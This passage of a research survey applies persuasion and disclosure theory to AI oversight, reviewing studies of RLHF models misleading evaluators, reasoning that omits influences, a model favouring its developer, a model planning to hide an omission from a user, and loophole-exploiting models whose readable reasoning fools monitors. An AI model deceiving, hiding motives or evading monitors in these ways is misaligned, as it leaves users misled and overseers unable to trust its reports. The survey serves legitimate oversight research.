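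Finally, readers differ in computing power. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, proves that choosing a set of true facts that raises a reader's belief above a given level is NP-complete. Roughly, this means a proposed set is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A sender with more computing power can therefore persuade people with facts that were public all along. The quick check covers only whether the chosen facts support the claim, not whether the remaining facts would undermine it. The NP-completeness result concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy.

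### One message for two audiences

A company might want investors to think its profits are high and a trade union to think they are low. In private, it would exaggerate its profits to the investors and understate them to the union, so neither should believe it. In public, a claim of high profits pleases the investors but also encourages the union to ask for more. If the two effects cancel out, the company has no reason to lie.

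Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, study a sender whose messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff and who hasn't committed to anything. They show that the presence of one audience can either discipline or subvert the sender's dealings with the other. Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, describes two extremes: mutual discipline, where the sender reveals everything in public but not in private, and mutual subversion, where the sender reveals everything in private but not in public. If the sender can prove its statements, mutual discipline disappears but mutual subversion remains possible.

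The auditor and the judge both see every report, so the reports look public, but the choice between the two wordings is in effect a private message to the auditor. A company that could do the same with its investors would avoid the constraints of speaking in public. Publishing a model's reasoning text for everyone therefore doesn't guarantee that everyone receives the same message.

This also limits what one can conclude from Dall'Ara's result that a sender facing many kinds of reader does as well with one signal for all of them as with a menu from which each reader chooses a signal. The readers in that result differ in how much effort it takes them to pay attention and in what they have at stake, but any of them who pays attention can tell the messages apart.

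A reader with several yes-or-no decisions is much like several judges who all see the same public message. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) uses this setting to model a misaligned AI. The AI knows a list of yes-or-no facts. A person guesses each one and earns a point for every correct guess, while the AI earns a point for every "yes" guess. If the facts are independent, the person gains nothing from the signal that is best for the AI, just as the judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's.

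If the facts are correlated, a message that exaggerates one of them may reveal something about the others, and the person can gain. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the person's score is at most one and a half times the score they would get from the prior alone. Part of the proof uses a strategy that is always available to the AI, which is to draw a decoy list at random from the prior and show it with the real list without revealing which is which. The person should then guess "yes" wherever either list has a "yes", because the odds are at least even. The AI's best signal must produce at least as many "yes" guesses as this strategy, which limits how many correct guesses are left for the person. In one example with six facts, the person gains 26%. These figures are upper limits on the benefit, and the theory guarantees only the score the person would have had with no AI.

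A reader can do better with several senders than with one. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults several AI models. Each model's objective rewards good treatment, but also the use of drugs from the company that paid for it. If the biases cancel out in a weighted average of these objectives, competition can leave the doctor as well off as a perfectly aligned model would. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer who care only about the verdict don't meet this condition, because no average of their payoffs depends on whether the defendant is guilty.

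### Is a trained model this kind of sender?

A developer fixes a model's weights before users ask their questions, and the weights largely determine how likely each message is in each situation. Collina and colleagues give this as an example of commitment in their theory. The model need not intend to persuade anyone. If training rewards approval, messages that win approval become more likely, regardless of why they win it.

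Even a reward that looks sensible can favour the two wordings. Suppose a developer rewards a model when an auditing model reaches the right answer and also when a person approves. In the courtroom example, full disclosure leads the auditing model to the right answer 100% of the time and gets the person's approval 30% of the time. The two-wording signal keeps the auditing model at 100% and raises approval to 60%, the highest rate possible. This doesn't show that training would discover such a code. Rewarding the person's accuracy instead of their approval would remove the two-wording signal's advantage.

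The analogy is weakest on the reader's side. The judge knows how often a "guilty" report is wrong, but overseers don't know this about a model's text, so the guarantee that a reader can't lose doesn't apply. Training also often uses a frozen reward model, trained to predict human approval, which doesn't start to discount messages as they change. Such a model can be closer to the judge who believes whatever the prosecutor suggests than to the Bayesian judge.

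The model and its reader may also share the same aims. The economist Tadepalli (2022) asked in *Bayesian Persuasion?* whether the theory could help people learn from AI. Eric Neyman replied that developers choose the model's reward, so they can simply penalise it for withholding information. Neyman thought the harder problem was getting true answers, which the theory assumes. Charlie Steiner added that a real AI might influence a judge by means other than evidence.

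Neyman's remedy works where the developer can check answers, because a sender rewarded for the reader's correct decisions has a strong incentive to be informative. Where the developer can't check them, the reward has to depend more on what convinces people.

### Training on human approval

The best-known experiment on this is now mostly of historical interest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people are expected to approve of. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

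| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

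The models' real accuracy barely improved. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that could be wrong and still pass every test its evaluators thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. On the question-answering task, the reward model never received the passage, and the model in training usually received too little of it to work out the answer. A sender without information about the state can't inform anyone about it, so training could make the model more persuasive but hardly more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues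 fixed the problems in one of the experiments, accuracy rose substantially and the evidence of misleading behaviour disappeared.

They did not repeat the study with people or retest the programming task, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since people in a hurry can't check long articles either. That is true of some oversight, but it means the experiment tests what happens when neither the sender nor the judge can see the facts. The size of the effect in ordinary training is still unknown.

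### Language models as strategic persuaders

More recent experiments use language models as both sender and reader. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models and found that only two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, matched established theory closely enough for its main experiments. Both are reasoning models that are now old.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for claims on controversial topics. The reader chose a position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The researchers trained a small Llama model as a sender by rewarding it for shifting the position of one reader, Llama-3.1-8B, and then tested it on two others. The table shows the average shift in position after three rounds of argument.

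| Reader | Small sender before training | Small sender after training | DeepSeek-R1 as sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

The sender's persuasive skill carried over to readers it had not encountered before, so it didn't depend on one particular model. But the choice of reader mattered as much as the choice of sender. The untrained small model was more persuasive to Mistral than DeepSeek-R1 was to Llama. A developer who measured persuasiveness only on Llama would badly underestimate the effect on Mistral, and might be equally wrong about the effect on people.

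Cheng and You recruited 45 people to assess whether the Llama reader's changes of opinion were reasonable, but didn't measure how far the arguments moved those people's own opinions. Controversial claims also usually have no known right answer, so the scores measure what the sender gains, not whether the reader decides better or worse.

Some simulations also give the reader an advantage that people lack. According to its instructions, the Bayesian reader in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) observes how the sender's signal works.

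## When does choosing which true facts to disclose mislead?

The prosecutor could design the investigation but had to report every result. Many other senders can't lie but can leave things out. In some cities, for example, a restaurant can choose whether to post its hygiene grade. In theory, suspicious readers can push such a sender into revealing almost everything, but real readers are often less suspicious than the theory requires. Even a sender who wants to help readers can mislead them by picking the wrong facts.

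### Why silence should give a seller away

Suppose a product has quality 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. The seller knows the quality, can prove it for free, and is paid a price equal to the buyers' average estimate of it.

| Sellers who stay silent | Buyers' estimate after silence | Seller who would do better by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | Quality 3 |
| Quality 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Quality 2 |
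| Quality 1 | 1 | None |

If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume average quality, so the best seller would disclose. Buyers would then know that a silent seller has quality 1 or 2, which gives the seller with quality 2 a reason to disclose too. Only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing, so buyers would know that a silent seller has quality 1.

Economists call this argument unravelling. Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981, and Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, sum it up as "no news is bad news". It suggests that a law against lying could achieve most of what a law requiring disclosure would. But many restaurants didn't post their hygiene grades until they had to, and many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well.

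The argument assumes that buyers can understand the facts, know the seller has them, and treat silence as bad news. It also assumes that disclosure costs the seller little.

Suppose half the sellers have never tested their products. Buyers can't tell an untested seller from one who is hiding a bad result, so their estimate after silence is 1.75. A seller with quality 2 still discloses, but a seller with quality 1 gains 0.75 points by staying silent. Some sellers may avoid testing so that nobody can demand the results.

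Fishman and Hagerty (2003) studied markets where some buyers can't understand what a seller discloses. Suppose all sellers have tested their products, but disclosing costs 0.15 points. If every buyer understands the disclosure, sellers with quality 2 and 3 still disclose. Now suppose only 20% understand it, and the rest keep their estimate of 2 whatever the seller does. The best seller gains 0.2 points by disclosing, which is still worth the cost, but the seller with quality 2 would gain only 0.1 and stays silent. If only 10% of buyers understand, nobody discloses, so even the buyers who could have used the information don't get it.

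Jin and colleagues tested the remaining assumption, that readers treat silence as bad news. In each round of their experiment, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a reader or said nothing. The reader guessed the number and earned more for accuracy, while the sender earned more for a high guess. Senders nearly always showed the highest numbers but withheld some middling ones. Withholding these increased their earnings because readers guessed too high after silence. Most readers either allowed fully for the sender's motives or ignored them completely.

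Readers improved when they learned the true number after every round, but much more slowly when feedback was delayed or covered only the whole group. Diners rarely get useful feedback, since they can learn little about a kitchen's hygiene from a meal.

### The truth in twenty numbers

A sender who is legally required to disclose facts can still make them hard to read. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, tested this with 294 people, who each played 30 rounds, switching between sender and reader. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could split it into as many as 20 numbers. A computer then picked whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. A 3 might appear as "3" or as "7, −10, 4, 2". The reader had a minute to guess the total. As before, senders wanted high guesses and readers wanted accurate ones.

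Senders used more than five numbers in their reports over half the time, although by the unravelling argument anyone with a secret number above 1 should report it simply. They used at least 15 numbers in more than 72% of cases when the secret number was 1 or 2, and five or fewer about as often when it was 9 or 10.

Senders profited from the complexity. Readers guessed about 1.2 too high when the secret number was 1 and 0.9 too high when it was 2. Measured from the lowest possible payoff, senders with a 2 earned 71% more than they would have if readers had always worked out the number. Readers earned about 30% less than they would have if they had known the number. Both patterns lasted into the second half of the game, even though everyone saw the number after each round.

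Most readers knew that long reports tended to come with low secret numbers. Asked afterwards about reports of 16 to 20 numbers, they put the average secret number at 2.5, when it was 3.6, and only 13% of participants overestimated it. Yet during the game their average guess for such reports was 4.2. Jin and colleagues think overconfidence explains much of the gap. A reader who hurriedly adds up a long report and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because senders with a 7 rarely write long reports. But about a third of those who took an adding test overestimated their own score, and such people tend to trust their sums.

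### An algorithm that wants to help

The senders in these experiments had a reason to mislead. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study a sender without one. Their algorithm has access to every feature of a case, such as a job application or a medical file, and shows a busy person only a few of them. It can't alter the features, and it is designed to help the person make the best possible decision.

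Let x be the full list of features, I the set that the algorithm shows, x_I their values, and σ the rule that chooses which to show. The two kinds of reader form different beliefs about x:

Naive reader: P(x | x_I)

Sophisticated reader: P(x | x_I, σ(x) = I)

A naive reader takes the displayed facts at face value and assumes the rest are average. A sophisticated reader also asks why the algorithm chose those facts. If a summary doesn't mention references, a naive recruiter might assume they are average, while a sophisticated one might wonder why the algorithm left them out.

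In an example adapted from the paper, the first feature is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm can show only one feature, and the reader must estimate both. Suppose it shows the first feature when their sum is odd and the second when it is even.

| True values | What the algorithm shows | Sophisticated reader's estimate of the other | Naive reader's estimate of the other |
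|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Second is 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 9 | First is 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 1 and 0 | First is 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 and 9 | Second is 9 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the clever rule, the sophisticated reader is always exactly right, but the naive reader's average squared error is 10.25. The simple rule of always showing the second feature would cut that error to 0.25. Replacing 9 with 99 raises the naive reader's error under the clever rule to about 1,225 and leaves it at 0.25 under the simple rule. The harm to the naive reader therefore has no upper limit. The choice of feature works as a code, like the prosecutor's two wordings for "guilty", but here the sender adopted the code to help.

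The reverse mistake, choosing a rule that suits a naive reader when the reader is sophisticated, can be just as large. If each feature is either 0 or 9, always showing the first is as good as any rule for a naive reader. But it leaves a sophisticated reader with an average squared error of 20.25, while a rule that chooses which feature to show based on whether the two match would leave no error.

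Guo and Spiess recommend designing for the naive reader. A sophisticated reader who knows the disclosure rule does at least as well as a naive one, so the naive reader's performance is a guaranteed minimum. Designing for the naive reader is also much easier to compute. When the reader can see only a few features, an algorithm can test every small set of features on the naive reader, whereas finding the best rule for a sophisticated reader is NP-hard even if the rule shows just one yes-or-no feature.

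They then simulated readers estimating the market value and other features of 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. The algorithm could show readers any of 43 features of each home, but not its market value. Errors in the market value counted for half of the loss, and a loss of 1 means a reader did no better than with no information.

| What a naive reader sees | Loss |
|---|---|
| The same ten features for every home | 0.39 |
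| Ten features chosen for each home | 0.16 |
| All 43 features | 0.24 |
| As many features as reduce the loss, chosen for each home | 0.13 |

Ten chosen features produced more accurate estimates of a home's value than all 43 did. Guo and Spiess explain that weakly relevant features add noise to the reader's estimate. But the algorithm chooses features by how much they reduce a loss that includes the home's true value, which would be unavailable in most real uses. It can therefore pick the facts that push a naive reader towards that value. Someone who wanted buyers to overpay could use the same method to push estimates up while showing only true facts.

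The sophisticated reader did slightly worse than the naive reader on real homes, with a loss of 0.26 compared with 0.25 when three features were chosen for each home. The sophisticated reader did better on data simulated from its assumptions about homes, so the likely problem is that real homes don't fit those assumptions. No people took part in any of these tests.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

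An AI explanation is also selective. Many details of a prompt can affect a model's answer, and its reasoning text mentions only some of them. A reader who assumes that the rest didn't matter is naive in Guo and Spiess's sense. To be sophisticated, the reader would need to know what determines which influences the text mentions, and nobody knows that in any detail.

Researchers can measure omissions by adding a detail to a prompt, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the model's text mentions the detail. Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models did this with hints in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, their text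 disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found rates from 40% to 90%. These rates depend on the scoring method, and three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart. Planted hints are becoming less useful as a test because newer models often ignore them.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) used more natural influences. For example, a user choosing a flight might mention in passing that people have criticised one airline's labour practices. In a second version, the user told the model to act on the remark and hide that it had done so. When the model's behaviour changed, another model checked its reasoning for the influence. The table shows how often the other model detected the influence in these cases, across seven models.

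| Task | Influence in passing | Instruction to use it and conceal it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice between two options | 16% | 62% |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 57% | 68% |
| Hard questions, with a pattern in the example answers | 5% for six models, 75% for the other | 60% |
| Choosing a software library | 93% | 94% |

Models told to hide an influence usually revealed it, because their reasoning mentioned the instruction. Influences they hadn't been told to hide were often harder to detect. A well-meant instruction to focus on practical factors cut detection on the everyday choices from 16% to 5%, but barely reduced how often the remark changed the decision.

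The omitted influence can matter greatly to the person affected. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one sentence about religion in loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the change reversed a decision, the model cited religion only 12% of the time. For one of two otherwise identical applications, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern, and for the other it said that good credit outweighed them. Both explanations relied on true facts about the applicant, but neither would have made a reader think of religion.

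*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest case to the seller who picks which facts to show. A user with an interesting job has an offer of a duller, better-paid one and asks for relevant research. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job, which makes the offer look better. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, its developer, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Someone who sees a single answer can't detect this pattern, even by checking every citation. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's showed a slight one against their own company. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so they warn against using the results to rank companies.

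### Brevity, training or strategy?

An omission is strategic if the model leaves something out because of how the reader would react. A model might also omit an influence because its answer is short, because training never rewarded mentioning it, or because nothing in the model represents it as a reason. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences without appearing in any of them. A naive reader gets the same wrong impression in every case, but asking the model for a fuller account is more likely to help if it omitted the influence because its answer was short.

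Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched the model's reasoning and final answer for words related to the hint. In 55% of cases the words appeared only in the reasoning, and in 12% they appeared in neither. They almost never appeared only in the answer. Reasoning texts are far longer than answers, so some of this gap must come from length alone.

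The gap also varied with the type of hint. It was 39% for a professor's opinion and 63% for information the model shouldn't have had. Strategy could explain that difference, but so could training that favours respectable-sounding answers. The gap was largest, at 72%, for hints about a supposed earlier answer, which a model would have little reason to hide. Young suggests that the pattern is a side effect of training on final answers, but the study didn't test this.

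Several kinds of evidence that models deliberately withhold information are inconclusive. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) asks models afterwards whether they noticed a hint, and counts a "yes" as deliberate omission. But a model that can still see the prompt may find the hint only when asked about it. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds that 65% of wrong reasoning texts sounded confident while the model's internal activity contained signs of an error. The paper describes this as concealment, but replacing that activity with activity from correct reasoning produced incoherent text instead of right answers. The model may therefore be unable to use the error signal that researchers can detect.

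The most direct evidence of intent is reasoning text in which a model plans an omission. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a reason for leaving someone off a list. In one sample, the model then wrote that "the user must never know", and in another it noted that the user wouldn't see its thoughts. These examples show that a model can write and carry out such a plan, but not how often it would do so without an inserted reason.

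In the experiments with people, senders showed strategy by writing long reports when they had low numbers to hide, and by withholding more when they expected readers to guess high if told nothing. The equivalent test for a model would keep the influence and the length limit fixed and vary the reader and what that reader would object to. Strategic omissions should change with the reader's likely reaction, while omissions due to brevity should mostly disappear when the length limit is raised. The test could fail if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model can internally distinguish tests from real use, though its output rarely mentions this.

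By this standard, the evidence on Claude Fable 5 is mixed. Its choice of papers followed Anthropic's interests, which brevity can't explain. But its summarised reasoning mentioned a possible conflict of interest more often where the bias was strong (58% of the time when the offer came from Anthropic) than where it was weak (5% of the time when the user would be leaving). A model trying to hide its bias would probably mention the conflict less often where the bias was strong.

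Training experiments could separate some of the other explanations. Betley and colleagues suggest that models may have learned not to admit bias because training penalized them for it. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model that differ only in that penalty. A rough version of this comparison already exists because Anthropic accidentally let training rewards depend on the reasoning text in about 8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.1% for Opus 4.8 and less than 0.01% for Opus 4.6. The two models with little exposure were not consistently more open about their biases than Opus 4.7, so this accident probably isn't the main cause of the omissions. Penalties on the final answers could still have had the same effect.

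## What can human overseers conclude from reasoning that a model can follow?

Most people who oversee an AI agent won't read its reasoning text, because agents write far too much of it. Usually a second model, the monitor, reads the text and reports what it finds, and a person acts on the report. The person can then benefit from reasoning that only a model can follow, provided the monitor reports what matters.

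### From writer to monitor to person

The monitor learns about the state only from what it reads, which is the reasoning text and sometimes the prompt, code or logs. Its report is therefore a garbling of that material in Blackwell's sense, so a perfect Bayesian reader does at least as well with the material as with the report. If the agent's real motive left no trace in the material, no report can recover it.

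A real person may still do much better with the monitor's report than with the raw text. Suppose one sentence in a 100-page text shows that an agent cheated, and the person has time to read only ten pages. The person will find the sentence 10% of the time. If the monitor reads everything and spots the sentence 80% of the time, its report contains far more usable information for this person.

How much the person gains depends on both kinds of mistake the monitor makes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight monitors on 237 solutions to hard physics problems. Three other runs of leading models had produced the solutions, and 107 contained an error that nobody had planted. The last column below follows from the two before it and shows how often a person would be right if they always accepted the monitor's verdict.

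| Monitor | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions passed | Person's correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 96% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 82% | 80% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 84% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 38% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97% | 8% | 48% |

A person with no monitor could accept every solution and be right 55% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught nearly every error, but it also flagged nearly every correct solution, so a person who followed it would be right less often.

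Most alarms are false when misconduct is rare, as with the medical test for a rare condition. At these error rates, only about 16% of Claude Fable 5's alarms would be genuine if 1% of texts involved misconduct.

Using several monitors helps if they make different mistakes. If three monitors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all fail on the same texts, the majority's accuracy stays at 80%.

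A monitor's independence from the writer also matters, but it can conflict with understanding the text. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) divides a monitor's shortfall into an information gap and an elicitation error. The information gap is how poorly the monitor predicts the writer's output from its text. The elicitation error is how poorly it judges whether an output has the property in question, such as cheating. A copy of the writer has no information gap, so it is the best reader of any private code the writer uses. But a copy is also most likely to share the writer's mistakes or, if the writer is misaligned, its aims. As with the prosecutor's two wordings for "guilty", a reader who understands the code helps others only by telling them what it means.

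The person depends less on the monitor if the report points to something they can check, such as a quoted sentence or a line of code. In the physics test, the monitors had to name the first false step, and on average they named the right one in only 26% of the flawed solutions. Someone who checked the named step would often have found nothing wrong there, and might have dismissed a correct alarm.

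Checking alarms also can't reveal what the monitor missed. For that, someone has to look at texts the monitor passed.

### When the monitor already knows the answer

Developers often test monitors on problems with known answers and give the monitors those answers. When Yeadon and colleagues provided the answers, the monitors' average balanced accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.80. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two percentages in the table above, so guessing scores 0.5.) But comparing the final answer with the correct one, without using the reasoning at all, would have scored 0.89.

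The gain came from solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The monitors flagged 30 percentage points more of these when they knew the right answer. For the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, flagging changed by −8 points (95% interval −20 to +3). An agent that cheats in a way that passes every test presents the same problem, because its output looks fine and only the process is wrong. The comparison is loose, however, because most of the 24 errors did not damage the main argument, and only two of the solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer.

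Yeadon and colleagues then showed seven of the monitors the same solutions, but told them that each solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. Flagging fell 66 points below its level with the true answer, and 39 points below its level with no answer. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions when given no answer, but only 19% when given the false one. Even when a monitor had previously named the exact faulty step, it passed the solution 55% of the time after being given the false answer.

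The monitor flagged sound solutions 58 points more often when they were paired with a conflicting false answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, it blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, although the solution had no known errors. So when a monitor reports a specific mistake, it may be justifying a verdict it reached by looking at the conclusion.

The paper acknowledges that relying on a trustworthy answer is sensible, but a developer may mistake the resulting score for evidence that the monitor can check reasoning. Reference answers also aren't always trustworthy. Of the 99 physics questions the team reviewed closely, 16 had a wrong or physically defective answer in the original benchmark.

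### Grading legibility from 0 to 4

People can check a monitor against the reasoning text only if they can follow the text. Emmons and colleagues have a model grade how well people can follow it on a five-point scale. The model also grades coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output.

| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unintelligible, or in a different language from the prompt | None of the necessary steps |
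| 1 | Small pieces make sense | A few relevant steps |
| 2 | Some parts make sense and others don't | Some steps, with several important ones missing |
| 3 | Mostly clear, with occasional difficult phrases | Most steps |
| 4 | Clear throughout | All the necessary steps |

The grader's instructions include examples about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A complete solution in German to a question in English gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage. A correct derivation followed by an invented "Newton's law of triangles" gets 4 for both, as long as the final answer is still 5. The scores reflect whether the text contains the necessary reasoning in readable form, even if other parts contradict it.

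Emmons and colleagues graded five models on hard questions that the models had answered correctly. Average legibility ranged from 97% to almost 100% of the maximum, and average coverage from 95% to 99%. They also used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a grader, and its scores were similar, though it gave Qwen3 235B 94% for legibility instead of 97%.

A grader gave DeepSeek-R1 99% for legibility, but people found its reasoning about overlapping events exhausting. The two results come from different tasks, and the grader's rubric doesn't penalise length.

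The evidence that the grader works is limited. The team tested it on edited solutions to one chemistry problem and on texts that they had encrypted, scrambled or cut. These tests show that it can detect severe damage, but the team didn't compare its scores with ratings from a panel of people. They also acknowledge that the grader's own ability determines which steps a text can skip and still get full marks. Roytburg and colleagues similarly warn that a text can read smoothly while skipping steps that only a strong model can fill in. A strong grader may fill them in without noticing that a person couldn't.

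*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) checked model graders against people. Ten models and two groups of licensed Korean lawyers judged whether answers to 44 legal problems covered each issue and decided it correctly. The strongest models agreed well with the lawyers, but weaker open models agreed only to a limited extent, so agreement with people has to be tested for each grader.

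### What developers disclose

In their November 2026 update, Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five things with each major model. One is a legibility score, which would use a 0–4 scale like the one above but with a grader calibrated against human ratings. Developers would report the average score for several types of task. The audit gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same marks.

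| Proposed disclosure | Current reporting by all three |
|---|---|
| Access to raw reasoning texts and relevant design details for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Legibility score | Partial |
| Several tests of faithfulness | Partial |
| Share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor | Partial |
| How much the reasoning text improves monitoring, compared with actions alone | Full |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish some evidence on legibility, but they define and measure it differently. Google DeepMind's reporting is closest to the proposed score. Anthropic and OpenAI publish faithfulness tests, which Google DeepMind doesn't do systematically in its safety reports.

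The existing disclosures are not reassuring. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported a substantial fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and released the model anyway. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still described the reasoning text as legible and informative. In one account of misaligned activity by its agents, OpenAI printed plain-language "translations" beside the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

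Calibration would make the legibility score more credible, but ratings measure only whether people think they can follow a text. None of the five disclosures requires a developer to measure whether the text helps people make better decisions.

### Readable text that hides cheating

A model's reasoning can get a nearly perfect legibility score even when the model is cheating. Anwar and colleagues trained small Qwen models on three tasks, each with a loophole. In the coding task, a program could pass by handling just the two tests the model had seen. In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number. In the third task, which was to translate theorems into Lean, any statement that compiled would pass, even a meaningless one.

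On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even though nothing in training rewarded the models for fooling it. The models wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that used the loophole. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor lowered the monitor's accuracy on all three tasks.

Legibility was at least 3.9 out of 4 in every case. Coverage varied much more:

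| Training reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the task's check | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Also satisfying the monitor | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Also making the text informative about the output | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Coverage is the more useful warning sign here, but it isn't reliable either. On the mathematics task, coverage was 3.3 both for the model that had learned to fool the monitor and for the model whose reasoning remained easy to monitor.

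The theory in the same paper explains why informative text may not help a monitor. Let X be the prompt, M the reasoning text, O the output, and θ whether the output has the property the monitor is looking for. If θ depends only on the prompt and the output, then

I(O; M | X) = I(θ; M | X) + I(O; M | θ, X)

The left-hand side measures everything the text reveals about the output that the prompt doesn't. Only the first term on the right concerns the property. For example, a text might reveal which variable names a program will use but nothing about whether it cheats.

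The first term also limits how much a perfect monitor can gain from the text:

gain in accuracy ≤ √( 2 I(θ; M | X) )

Information here is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If the text carries 0.03 bits (about 0.02 nats) of information about cheating, reading it can raise accuracy by at most about 20 percentage points. A real monitor may gain much less, or nothing.

### Faithful text and successful monitoring

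A faithful text is not always easy to monitor, and a monitor can succeed even when the text is unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each.

In one study, DeepSeek-14B analysed code for security flaws. Suppressing an internal direction linked to spotting a flaw changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the model's written reasoning reflected something that affected its answers. Three OpenAI models graded the analyses by majority vote, with access to the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Their grade was exactly right 42% of the time, whereas grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time.

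The judges marked only 4 of the three models' 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that a hidden null character, which marks the end of a string, would make a program reserve too little memory. The functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same character, so copying the string couldn't overflow the memory. The judges unanimously accepted the claim, but two human reviewers rejected it. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two reviewers scored 0.56 with each other, and the judges scored about 0.15 with either reviewer.

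In the other study, a prompt claimed that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed in all 22 test cases. But a rule based only on the final answers would have done equally well, and seven attempts to locate the claim's effect inside the model failed. The monitor's success therefore gave no evidence that the reasoning was faithful.

Li and colleagues suggest that anyone making a claim about oversight should state which links from model to monitor they tested and which they assumed. Their second study would support using the monitor to flag answers swayed by similar hints, but not showing students the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer.

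Both studies are small and used older models as judges, the newest being GPT-5.4. Newer monitors would probably do better on the code, but they would still need separate evidence of faithfulness.

### Do people need to read any of it?

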